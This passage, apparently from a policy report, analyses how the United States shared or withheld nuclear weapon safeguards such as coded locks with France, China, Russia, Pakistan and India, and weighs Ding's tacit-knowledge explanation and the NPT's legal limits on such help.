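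A national before-and-after comparison is limited because many other things change on the roads in the same years. Seat belt laws offered a better test because American states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. It uses data on how many people wore belts, mostly from counts by observers at intersections.

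People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so in a simple comparison, states with more belt use had more occupant deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. Belt use rose by about 11 percentage points where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, and by about 22 points where they could stop a car for the missing belt alone.

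More belt use was then associated with fewer deaths inside cars. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year. To test whether belted drivers take more risks, they looked at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's belt can't protect. More of these people should die if belted drivers become careless, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase. They thought some earlier studies, including Garbacz's later ones, had found an increase because they ignored people's reasons for wearing belts.

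The finding has held up fairly well. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced it and extended the data to 2019. The stricter laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent, and the main estimates again showed no effect on people outside cars. However, when they weighted more populous states more heavily, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from the weaker law to the stricter one. Some drivers may have taken more risks, but the data on road deaths give little support to Peltzman's claim that riskier driving completely offsets the safety gains.

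Seat belts may be a poor guide to other devices, though. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes significantly reduced collisions or injuries among individual drivers. They suggested that drivers used the added safety to travel faster. Antilock brakes are more like a weapon lock than seat belts are, because they are meant to prevent the accident itself.

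The effect may also be stronger in nuclear forces than on the roads. Most drivers probably don't think about their seat belt when they choose a speed, but military planners set alert levels deliberately, knowing what their locks can do, and they usually want their weapons to be ready. A giver can therefore learn more from the recipient's war plans and storage habits than from road statistics.

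## Passing on complex weapon safeguards: France, China and Russia

American officials could pass on the idea of a coded lock in a speech, but they could not share many later safeguards this way because designers built them into the weapon itself.

An environmental sensing device (ESD), for example, lets a weapon arm only after detecting the conditions of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. To build one, engineers need to know exactly how their own missile behaves in flight. They also have to work out which other events might produce similar readings, such as a fall from a crane or a train crash. An American drawing would give them the right settings for an American missile, but not for their own.

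Some safeguards are part of a warhead's basic design rather than separate devices, so engineers can't easily add them later. One is one-point safety. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, defines a weapon as "one-point safe" if its conventional explosive can go off at any single point without causing a significant nuclear explosion. Another is insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. China first claimed to have shown that its devices worked with this explosive in a nuclear test in July 1996, the month of its last test.

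Helping another country with such safeguards therefore exposes weaknesses on both sides. The recipient's engineers have to say where their weapon might fail, and the helper's questions reveal which failures it has had to fix in its own weapons.

### Negative guidance for France

France was a difficult American ally. It had built its bomb against American wishes, and in 1966 President de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's military command. In 1970, President Nixon decided to help the French program. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais explains in *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* (WMD Junction) that the United States could not stop the program and preferred to have a stake in it.

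The help began with missile reliability and nuclear safety. In November 1971 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, wrote to his French counterpart, Jean Blancard, about the safety procedures and systems they could discuss. The letter, which Rogers (1971) passed on in *Military Relations with France*, ruled out any exchange of Restricted Data, the legal category for weapon design information. In early 1973 Laird reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* that both sides had found the first two conferences useful. Spiers (1973) wrote in *US – French Military Cooperation* that the American team was impressed to find French safety practice on a par with its own.

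The French also wanted help with their warheads, which was legally much harder to give. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained a way around the difficulty to the French armed forces minister, Robert Galley, in August 1973. They met in California, with a cover story ready in case reporters noticed Galley's plane. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Kissinger telling Galley that where the Americans could not supply information, "we can critique what you are doing." He compared this to a seminar in which the French might describe three possibilities and the Americans would tell them that one was wrong and another was complicated.

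This was negative guidance. If a French team had eight possible designs, only one of which would work, and each answer ruled out half of those remaining, three answers would be enough to find it. Twenty answers could pick out one design from about a million. History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011) compares the method to twenty questions.

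Real engineers would learn more slowly, because the expert can only react to what they propose and cannot confirm a design they have not thought of. A country with its first crude bomb might not know what to ask, so negative guidance works best for a recipient that is already close to a solution, as France was after 13 years of nuclear testing.

Foster told Galley that it was also hard to choose what to share. About 100,000 Americans worked in the areas that the French would ask about, and Foster's staff would have to search 15 years of their results for the few that France could use. He thought it harmful to tell a man with a faulty missile about "the whole world of technology." The hardest subject was protecting missiles from the effects of nearby nuclear explosions, because each problem needed its own tests. The Americans also had to know what the French were trying to do. When they discussed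 how many warheads a missile should carry, Kissinger assured Galley that he could disguise his real targets by adding false ones to the list.

Negative guidance was useful for far more than safety. A White House paper from autumn 1973, held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records an agreement to provide such guidance on the trigger of the French warhead. French leaders seem to have cared more about this kind of help than about help with safety. In March 1974 a Pentagon official noted that they did not consider the program on safety and warhead handling "particularly valuable", according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*.

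The Americans also used the program as leverage. In February 1975, Kissinger told Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, "We have to dribble this out," so that the United States would look generous while keeping control. By August, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was complaining about the slow pace of the missile talks and asking for negative guidance on submarines and multiple warheads. Kissinger admitted there had been foot-dragging. Slow delivery helps a giver that wants favors in return, but it is a poor way to share a safeguard because the recipient's weapons stay dangerous in the meantime.

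The public learned of the arrangement in 1989 from "The Covert French Connection", an article by the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman. He argued that the program had almost certainly broken American law, although the exchanges had mostly avoided weapon designs. The White House denied any violation, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The two governments had already given their safety work a firmer legal basis in 1985, when they amended an older agreement to allow exchanges of some classified information on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities.

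### China asks for locks

China asked for permissive action links (PALs) through Harold Agnew, the physicist who had toured NATO's nuclear bases in 1960 and later directed Los Alamos. According to Hecker, Agnew visited China's Lop Nur test site as a private citizen in 1982, and his hosts asked him for help with the locks. When he passed the request on in Washington, the Department of Energy told him the Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. This was an odd reason, because the treaty's ban on helping others acquire nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

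The Tiananmen protests of 1989 gave China and the United States a new reason to worry about who would control Chinese weapons during a political crisis. China asked about PALs again in the following years, but the United States again declined because officials feared that China could learn how to bypass the PALs on American weapons.

Scientists from the two weapons programs had meanwhile been visiting each other. In June 1988 the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia brought five weapon scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. Two years later five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Only two of them were weapon scientists. The other three worked in intelligence analysis, which gave China good reason to suspect spying. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew the visitors' backgrounds and still gave them extraordinary access. When Chinese visitors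 asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994, the Department of Energy refused.

In May 1994 Hecker and his colleagues sent the department their assessment of Chinese weapons. They believed that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling. The warheads did not seem to be one-point safe and apparently had no insensitive explosives. If so, a fire or a dropped warhead could have been far more serious in China than in the United States. After a few years of friendly visits, the Americans had a fairly detailed opinion of which accidents Chinese warheads might not withstand. This shows why a weapons program might hesitate to discuss safety with foreigners.

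After another visit in October, Hecker recommended that the laboratories work together on basic science, civilian uses of defense technology, nonproliferation and weapon safety. He wanted to begin with basic science because it was the easiest way to build trust. Chinese scientists were particularly interested in weapon safety, but the State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it. Many in Washington worried about espionage and about China's links to the nuclear and missile programs of Pakistan and North Korea.

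The joint work that followed was useful but did not involve warheads. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear materials. Los Alamos hoped such projects would build enough trust to discuss weapon safety later. However, they took place largely outside the Chinese weapons laboratory, and the American scientists lost the close contacts they had made there.

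### The Cox report

The exchanges ended in 1999. A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox had first investigated whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. It turned to nuclear espionage after officials learned that documents a Chinese man brought to the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 contained details of American warheads. The Cox report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons.

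An official review panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, but thought it had probably used the information to guide its own designs instead of copying American ones. The panel also pointed out that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable for the safety and control of weapons. Congress paid little attention to that advice. By then, press reports had made Los Alamos the center of a spy scandal, and the government had dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. He later pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

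China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. The accusations had embarrassed its scientists at home, where people began to believe that the heroes of the Chinese bomb had stolen their ideas. When Hecker tried to restart the exchanges in 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American weapons complex, could get officials in Washington to accept "legal", but not "beneficial". He tried several times in 2005 and 2006, but the letter never went out.

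Less sensitive help continued through civilian organizations. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from other places. China could use better doors, alarms and inventories without revealing how its warheads worked. Hecker believes some of these practices reached military sites through China's own civilian experts, but he is not sure how many.

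### Equipment and joint work in Russia

American and Soviet weapon scientists worked together before the Soviet Union collapsed. Their governments had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured one of the other's nuclear tests, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists calculated the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened.

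Instruments that close to a bomb can also pick up signals that reveal something about its design. The two teams therefore had to agree on what equipment each could bring and what it could record. Engineers comparing weapon safeguards would face much the same problem.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 made Russia's need for help urgent. Thousands of warheads had to travel long distances by rail through a country that was running out of money. Congress responded with the Nunn-Lugar program, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It paid for finished equipment such as armored blankets, parts to improve rail cars, and gear for dealing with accidents. Americans could supply the blankets without seeing the warheads they would cover.

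The laboratories soon began work that required more contact between engineers. Hecker first visited Russia's main weapons laboratories in 1992, and American and Russian scientists began joint projects in basic physics and the protection of nuclear materials. In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which let their specialists share unclassified technical information about keeping warheads safe. Work under the agreement lasted until 2007.

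One project was TOBOS, a system for monitoring nuclear containers. The Russians built it themselves with American help, so they did not need to search it for hidden transmitters, and they could repair it. The Americans could advise on monitoring a container without learning everything about its contents.

### Contacts in 2026

Little of this cooperation survives. Russia ended most joint nuclear security work on its territory at the end of 2014, the year it annexed Crimea. Its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made a revival even less likely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in 2026.

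Hecker describes military and technical cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent". Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford program that worked with Chinese nuclear experts on dangers such as radiological terrorism between 2014 and 2020. In July 2026 American and Chinese specialists met at the nuclear security center near Beijing that their governments had jointly opened ten years earlier, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that helped organize the meeting. Such meetings keep people acquainted, but the participants don't have the authority to share a weapon safeguard.

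Chinese weapon scientists have kept closer ties with Russia. The two countries' laboratories began working together in 1992, and in 2020 the head of the Chinese laboratory wrote to his Russian counterparts about their long and continuing cooperation.

### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding uses the need for tacit knowledge and trust to explain why the United States shared safeguards with some rivals and not others. He argues that a government can share a simple safeguard with a rival whose engineers it has never met, but can share a complex one only if engineers on both sides already have a record of working together.

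Ding therefore compares four cases by whether the safeguards were simple or complex and whether the two countries' engineers had a record of working together. The Soviet Union heard about a simple lock in the early 1960s, although its weapon engineers had hardly any contact with the Americans. Russia received help with complex safeguards in the 1990s, after its scientists had worked with Americans. China wanted complex safeguards at about the same time but had no comparable record of cooperation, and did not get them. The fourth case is Pakistan after 2001.

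He draws on historical documents and 20 interviews. The interviews are valuable because governments still keep many of the papers secret, and because participants can explain why a meeting went badly. But scientists who spent years on these exchanges may overestimate how much personal relationships mattered.

Four cases are very few for testing a theory with two main causes, especially since the countries also differed in other ways. The United States was the giver in all four, so the pattern might reflect American secrecy rules and politics more than anything general about safeguards.

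The Soviet collapse is the most obvious alternative explanation for the Russian case. The US government feared losing track of Soviet weapons, and Russian laboratories needed money. Hecker expected similar turmoil in China's nuclear program when he visited in 1994, but did not find it. The two cases therefore differ in how desperate the recipient was, as well as in how well the engineers knew each other.

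The dates partly support Ding. The Joint Verification Experiment took place three years before the Soviet collapse, and the warhead safety exchange continued until 2007, when Russia had recovered much of its wealth and confidence. The emergency of 1991 therefore does not fully explain the cooperation, though it probably explains why it grew so quickly and why Congress was willing to pay for it. Ding's account better explains why the work could move from blankets and rail cars to projects like TOBOS.

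American domestic politics is the main rival explanation for China. It accounts for the end of the laboratory exchanges, which the Cox report brought about, but not for Washington's earlier refusal to share PALs. The refusal Agnew described came in the early 1980s, more than 15 years before the scandal, when the United States and China were cooperating against the Soviet Union. American and Chinese weapon scientists barely knew each other then, so the refusal fits Ding's theory.

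Politics had a deeper influence in the 1990s, however. American and Chinese scientists wanted to build the kind of relationship that Ding considers necessary, but officials kept them from working together on weapon safety. A record of cooperation is partly the result of earlier political decisions, so it isn't a cause wholly separate from politics. Hecker took part in these events and was frustrated by the officials, which may bias his account, but the restrictions on the program are clear enough.

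It is also unclear how much contact counts as a record. By 1994 American and Chinese weapon scientists had been meeting for over a decade, longer than the six years between the Joint Verification Experiment and the warhead safety agreement with Russia. But most of the Chinese contacts were tours and lectures, while the Americans and Soviets had measured nuclear explosions together. Joint work is probably a better test than years of contact. Ding's theory would be more convincing if researchers could apply that test to a new case before knowing whether the transfer had succeeded.

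Hecker also points out that the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so their scientists could work together as peers. China had carried out about 45 and would have had more to learn. The United States therefore risked giving away more in an exchange with China and could expect to learn less in return. This could explain much of the difference between the two cases, even if American engineers had known their Chinese colleagues just as well.

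France, which is not among Ding's four cases, fits his theory fairly well. It received the more sensitive guidance after French and American specialists had worked together on missiles and safety. But France was also an ally, and Kissinger could slow the exchange whenever he wanted, however well the engineers got along.

Hecker and his colleagues suspected in 1994 that Russia had already helped China with PALs. The two countries' weapons programs had resumed contact only in 1992, after about three decades of complete separation. If Russia did share the locks that quickly, a long working relationship is not essential for sharing them. The evidence is thin, though. Russian publications describe a great deal of joint research with China but contain little about safety or security.

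These cases support a weaker version of Ding's thesis. A complex transfer is much more practical between engineers who have worked together, and it is hard to see how something like TOBOS could have succeeded without them. But their governments must also keep letting them meet, as the United States and Russia did for nearly two decades after 1988.

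## Nuclear security assistance to Pakistan

After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. As with China, the help did not extend to the warheads themselves, partly because of American law and partly because Pakistan did not want Americans near them.

### From the first tests to September 2001

Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after a round of Indian tests. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) reports that the Clinton administration then debated whether to share security techniques with Pakistan. Atomic scientists favored sharing them, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that doing so would be illegal. The administration also still hoped to make Pakistan give up its weapons, and offering to protect them would have weakened that effort.

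General Pervez Musharraf seized power in a coup in October 1999, which gave Americans a new reason to ask who controlled Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Lewis recalls that a friend wrote an article that year calling for the government to declassify basic information about permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons. Pakistan could then have learned about PALs without receiving anything directly.

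Pakistan had begun to organize the protection of its nuclear weapons. *Nuclear-armed Jihadis* (Sanger 2009) describes how the army gave the job to Khalid Kidwai, an artillery officer who came to head the Strategic Plans Division, the military office that runs the arsenal. Pakistan's leaders feared that the West would press harder for disarmament if they seemed to have a few bombs and no system for keeping them safe. Kidwai had to learn nuclear safety from the Americans without revealing how to disable Pakistan's weapons. He had seen how carefully the Americans guarded their own secrets when he trained at an American artillery school in 1979, where the staff sent foreign officers on trips whenever the course turned to nuclear weapons.

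The United States and Pakistan had some contact on nuclear security before September 2001. Grotto and Hammer report in *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan* that a "Liaison Committee" of American and Pakistani scientists met in 2000 to help Pakistan create secure codes for its arsenal.

The attacks of September 2001 made Pakistan's nuclear security an urgent concern. That summer two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Abdul Majeed, had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. Mahmood had helped build Pakistan's uranium centrifuges and designed a reactor to make plutonium. He told associates that the Pakistani bomb belonged to all Muslims. He had left the program in 1999, after his sympathy for extremists began to frighten his colleagues. George Tenet, the CIA director, later called the intelligence about the meeting "frustratingly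 vague", but it was clear that a man with wide knowledge of the program had talked to al-Qaeda.

Secretary of State Colin Powell soon offered Musharraf help with nuclear security, but Pakistan had reason to distrust the offer. As American forces prepared to attack the Taliban, Musharraf reportedly ordered the arsenal moved to at least six new secret sites. According to *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2007), a report for the US Congress, Pakistani leaders did not know whether the United States would strike their nuclear sites if Pakistan refused to help against the Taliban.

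### What Pakistan received

Feroz Hassan Khan is a retired Pakistani brigadier who worked on arms control in the Strategic Plans Division. His *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* says the division accepted American training but declined technology that seemed intrusive or likely to expose secrets. American accounts list a good deal of equipment as part of the assistance, however, so the division probably refused only some kinds of hardware.

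The US Energy and State Departments designed the program and borrowed heavily from their work in Russia. Published accounts say that it supplied:

- fences, surveillance systems, intrusion detectors and identity checks for nuclear sites;
- radiation detectors, and equipment for tracking nuclear material that left a secure area;
- helicopters and night-vision goggles;
- training in the United States, and money for a training center in Pakistan;
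- a model for screening the people who work with nuclear weapons.

Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, did most of the training. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* (Lewis, 2010) reports that it taught about 200 Pakistanis, who went home and taught others. Some practical know-how thereby reached Pakistani sites that no American could visit, but the instructors could not see how their lessons worked there. The training center was due to open in 2007 but was still not operating in 2010.

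Pakistan adapted the screening program to its own concerns. The American version in Russia had included alcohol and drug tests, but Lewis found that the Pakistani version seemed to focus more on money and religious attitudes. Kidwai told Sanger that his staff monitored employees' bank accounts, foreign trips and meetings with possible extremists.

The $100 million was small compared with the roughly $10 billion in known American aid to Pakistan between 2001 and 2007. The figure is also uncertain, because Lewis could not tell whether it included some helicopters and goggles that the United States gave Pakistan openly.

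The Bush administration withheld permissive action links (PALs) and other safeguards built into a warhead, including environmental sensing devices (ESDs), because its lawyers had concluded that helping Pakistan's weapons program would be illegal. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) explains that officials could often share equipment with other uses, such as fencing, but not equipment useful only in a weapon. U.S. assistance could therefore make a bomb harder to steal but could do little to stop a thief from using it.

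### The disclosure, and conflicting reports about locks

The New York Times had known about the program for more than three years when it published Sanger and Broad's article on 18 November 2007. The Bush administration had asked the newspaper to wait, arguing that early disclosure could hurt the effort to secure the weapons. Publicity would have been awkward for Musharraf, who had violently anti-American opponents at home.

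By 2007 the assistance was no longer much of a secret. NBC had reported in February 2004 that the United States was spending millions to protect Pakistan's weapons. The New Yorker described the equipment and the legal argument over PALs two years later, and Kidwai acknowledged "international" help in a talk in late 2006. After Musharraf imposed emergency rule in early November 2007, The New York Times told the White House that it was looking at the story again, and the White House withdrew its request that the newspaper hold it.

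Reports disagree about whether the United States helped Pakistan acquire permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. NBC said that American money was helping Pakistan develop "secret authorization codes". Its producer, Robert Windrem, wrote in 2007 that the United States had secretly given Pakistani scientists technology and training in 2003 to develop PALs. Kerr and Nikitin also cite press reports that Pakistan received PALs in 2003. However, Sanger and Broad reported that the administration had decided it could not share them, and Lewis thought this settled the question. Feroz Khan also writes that Pakistan accepted no PALs.

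The accounts may be compatible. Officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had previously shared "ideas — but not technologies" about such safeguards, though the article does not identify the recipients. Windrem told Columbia Journalism Review that his sources had described "table top" discussions of how PALs work. Americans could have explained the principle in such a meeting, as they had to the Soviets, without handing over a device or a drawing. The evidence that Pakistan received American hardware is weak, but some conversation about PALs is quite plausible.

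Windrem thought the difference hardly mattered, because a country that can build a nuclear weapon can easily make a PAL. That is probably true of a simple coded switch, but less so of a modern tamper-resistant lock.

Pakistan says it built its own locks, and Kidwai told Sanger that they were just as safe as the American ones. Mahmud Ali Durrani, a retired Pakistani major general, judged Pakistan's system less sophisticated than American PALs in *Pakistan's Strategic Thinking and the Role of Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for Sandia (Durrani 2004). Relying on what officials told him, he describes a system that splits a weapon's arming code among three people. No single person on the ground can send the whole code, though a lone pilot may receive it in flight.

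Lewis doubts that the Pakistani devices are PALs at all. He thinks they are probably coded switches that let a crew arm the weapon from the cockpit or the missile launcher. Someone with time and skill might get around an external switch, or learn a code that many weapons share. If he is right, Pakistan had the idea of a coded lock but had not matched the part of the American technology that is hardest to pass on.

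### The hidden off switch

American engineers could not have fitted a PAL to a Pakistani bomb without learning how the bomb worked. Feroz Khan gives this as a basic objection to any transfer and adds, "No country shares such secrets." Pakistan was more interested in the general concept, which its own engineers could apply. Durrani recommended that it learn American technologies and procedures for protecting nuclear assets without revealing its military secrets to a foreign power. Both positions made sense, but they left the United States little to share, because the general concept of a PAL had been public since the early 1960s.

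Negative guidance, which had worked with France, would have been harder to arrange with Pakistan. Lewis presumes that Pakistan would have supplied neither its weapon designs nor the people to discuss them. Unlike France, Pakistan also had reason to fear that American troops would try to seize its weapons.

Pakistani officials also suspected that American equipment inside their warheads, even a lock that fitted perfectly, could contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off. Sanger writes that they would "undoubtedly" have been right, but he offers no evidence of such a plan. The suspicion was still reasonable, because American leaders would have badly wanted such a switch if extremists had taken power in Islamabad. It would also have made Pakistan's defense against India depend on American goodwill.

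The United States would have found it very difficult to prove that there was no switch. Pakistani engineers could have taken one lock apart, but they would not have learned what was in the others. The tamper protection in the best PALs, meant to keep out a thief, would also have made it harder for the owner to check what was inside. Locks made in Pakistan avoided this problem, even if they were worse.

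Lewis suspects that Pakistani officials also had a more ordinary worry, that talking to Americans would give away secrets. Even discussing fences could do this, because anyone who knows where a fence is going has a good idea of where to look for a weapon. Pakistan depends on secrecy to protect its arsenal from an Indian first strike. It therefore set three conditions for the program: it would accept no intrusion it considered unwarranted, it would choose the technology itself, and the Strategic Plans Division would be the final recipient of everything.

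American officials gave Pakistan further reasons for caution. When a senator asked Condoleezza Rice in 2005 what would happen to Pakistan's nuclear weapons after a radical Islamic coup, she answered that the United States was "prepared to try to deal with it." According to *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Pentagon has reportedly drawn up plans to seize the weapons if Pakistan loses control of them. Such plans may be sensible as a last resort, but they make American requests to visit storage sites look like reconnaissance.

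Help that arouses this suspicion can do harm. Lewis warns that if Pakistani leaders believed their talks with the Americans had revealed where the weapons were, they might assemble and move them early in a crisis. They might also hide a few complete weapons in peacetime, outside the normal system of control. This danger comes from the recipient's distrust of the giver, so it is separate from the argument that locks encourage their owner to keep weapons ready.

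Lewis and Feroz Khan both looked for ways to help Pakistan without requiring access to its sensitive sites. Khan suggested placing American radiation sensors at bridges over the Indus and other chokepoints, since Pakistan was unlikely to accept them inside those sites. Lewis saw no need to give Pakistan detailed designs for permissive action links (PALs). He suggested that the United States could instead declassify more information about safety features, or share it with China or France on the understanding that they would pass it on to Pakistan. Pakistan could then build its own safety features without letting Americans in or having to trust American equipment.

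### What the program achieved

American officials knew what they had paid for and whom they had trained, but they often didn't know what happened afterward. One former official told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished." Sanger writes that Kidwai sent the Americans progress reports but turned away auditors who asked to see how Pakistan was spending the money.

Some dangers were much easier to address than others. Guards can learn fairly quickly to lock up warheads and store them apart from their triggers. Checking a uranium plant is harder, because managers can understate how much material they have produced or claim that some of it is stuck in the pipes. Screening employees is harder still. Kidwai estimated that about 2,000 employees had "critical knowledge" of the nuclear program. If 1 percent of them were willing to help extremists, the screening program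 would have to find 20 people.

Feroz Khan agrees that outsiders cannot measure how well Pakistan's system works, but points out that this is true of every nuclear power. A radiation detector may pass every test and still miss a thief who knows how much material sets it off and steals less. Kidwai, when pressed, reminded Americans that their own Air Force had lost track of nuclear weapons for 36 hours in 2007.

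Most assessments from those years were cautiously favorable. Two American intelligence reports in November 2007 concluded that the arsenal was safe under current conditions. Lewis judged in 2010 that the assistance had been successful "by most anecdotal measures" and that the weapons were largely secure in peacetime. He worried more about a crisis, when Pakistan might assemble the weapons and send them into the field. Kerr and Nikitin (2010) noted that officials in both countries remained confident but that instability in Pakistan could affect the safeguards. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, was less reassuring, calling the Bush program only a first step. It thought opportunities for theft were growing.

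No terrorist group is known to have stolen a Pakistani nuclear weapon, but this is weak evidence that the program worked, because there might well have been no theft without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a theft without American help was 1 percent a year. Pakistan would still have had a 78 percent chance of getting through the 25 years since 2001 without one. If the program had cut the risk in half, the chance of no theft would have been 88 percent.

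Pakistan also did a great deal on its own to improve nuclear security. It created a force of about 10,000 troops to guard its nuclear sites, and A. Q. Khan's smuggling persuaded its leaders that they needed better protection. American training may have improved these efforts, but nobody outside Pakistan can separate the effect of the training from that of Pakistan's own work.

The program's status after 2007 is unclear. Grotto and Hammer report that some people believed it had ended that year, while others described talks in May 2009 about expanding it, which Pakistan denied. Meanwhile, American officials were still providing training and detection equipment for ports, airports and border crossings.

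Pakistan's arsenal has grown since the program began. Kerr and Nikitin put it at about 60 warheads in 2007 and, in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016), at 110 to 130. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 170 in 2025. They also describe short-range missiles that Pakistan developed to stop an Indian invasion. A Pakistani weapons official said in 2013 that the country stored each warhead in three or four parts at different places and assembled it only at the last moment. That precaution is harder to maintain for a battlefield weapon that troops may need quickly.

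Kristensen and colleagues write that American confidence in Pakistan's nuclear security has turned to concern over the past decade and a half, largely because of these short-range weapons. However, the Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 2018 that Pakistan was taking steps to improve security, and it has not publicly raised the subject as a concern since. President Biden nevertheless called Pakistan "one of the most dangerous nations in the world" in 2022.

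In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Arsenal is Becoming More Vulnerable*, the terrorism researcher Sara Harmouch is more pessimistic about the situation in 2026. She argues that American intelligence, troops in Afghanistan, cooperation with Pakistan and Pakistan's own safeguards together kept al-Qaeda away from the weapons. The troops have left, and the United States suspended broad security aid to Pakistan in 2018. The army that guards the arsenal is now also fighting a war on the Afghan border, and Pakistan reorganized its nuclear command in 2025. Harmouch wants the two governments to revive their nuclear security dialogue. She makes a good case for more contact, but her argument cannot show how much the $100 million contributed because she credits all the barriers together.

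American motives have also become more complicated. The EurAsian Times (2026) reported that in March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, named Pakistan among the biggest nuclear threats to the American homeland. Her warning drew attention to the possibility that Pakistan would build missiles able to reach the United States. The American government will find it harder to justify helping Pakistan protect its warheads if it worries that they could be aimed at the United States.

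### Offers to India

Much less is known about similar offers to India, which also built nuclear weapons outside the Nonproliferation Treaty and so faced much the same legal obstacles. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pledges to Assist India With Technology* reports that in January 2004 the United States was especially concerned about Indian nuclear safety and had offered wider contacts between the two countries' nuclear regulators. Regulators normally deal with civilian reactors, so this was very different from an offer to protect warheads.

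Some Americans wanted to do more. Harold Agnew, who had passed on China's request for PALs, told Sanger and Broad that any country that "joins the club" should get help with them, and named India as an example. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, proposed that Washington refuse to help India design weapons but stay open to working on their safety and security. Neither proposal is evidence that the government offered India PALs.

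Durrani thought most of his advice to Pakistan would probably suit India as well. He also proposed that the two countries agree to keep their warheads separate from their missiles and aircraft, even in a crisis, until a major war had begun. They could do this without American technology, although each would have to believe the other was keeping the agreement.

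## Legal limits on sharing weapon safety technology

American officials cited legal restrictions when they refused China permissive action links (PALs) in 1982, and again when they decided against offering them to Pakistan after 2001. The relevant laws are the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, which restricts what nuclear powers may do for other countries, and the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts what the US government may tell foreigners about nuclear weapons.

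### The two bans in Article I

Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the official text published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), contains a ban on transfer and a ban on assistance. The ban on transfer forbids nuclear-weapon states to hand over nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", so the United States could not legally give a finished bomb even to Britain.

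A PAL is not a weapon, so the ban on transfer could cover it only through the word "control". The negotiators argued about control because the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe for its allies to use in a war. Degtyarev and Semenov write in *Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* that Washington told its allies the treaty would allow this as long as any decision needed "two keys". The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalled that the two sides never formally defined "control". Moscow declared that it was not bound by the American interpretation but did not openly object, partly because it had nuclear weapons on its own allies' territory.

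*Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*, a 2005 Congressional Research Service report, suggests that a narrow reading of "control" would mean another state's ability to use the weapon. Under that reading, giving Pakistan a lock for its bombs would not transfer control, because Pakistan already controlled them.

The main obstacle is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance. Nuclear-weapon states promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or to gain control over them. The Congressional Research Service writes that the negotiators meant "manufacture" to cover the whole process of getting a bomb, because they realized that almost any nuclear help could be useful to a weapons program. Even a hint about a technical problem might therefore count as assistance.

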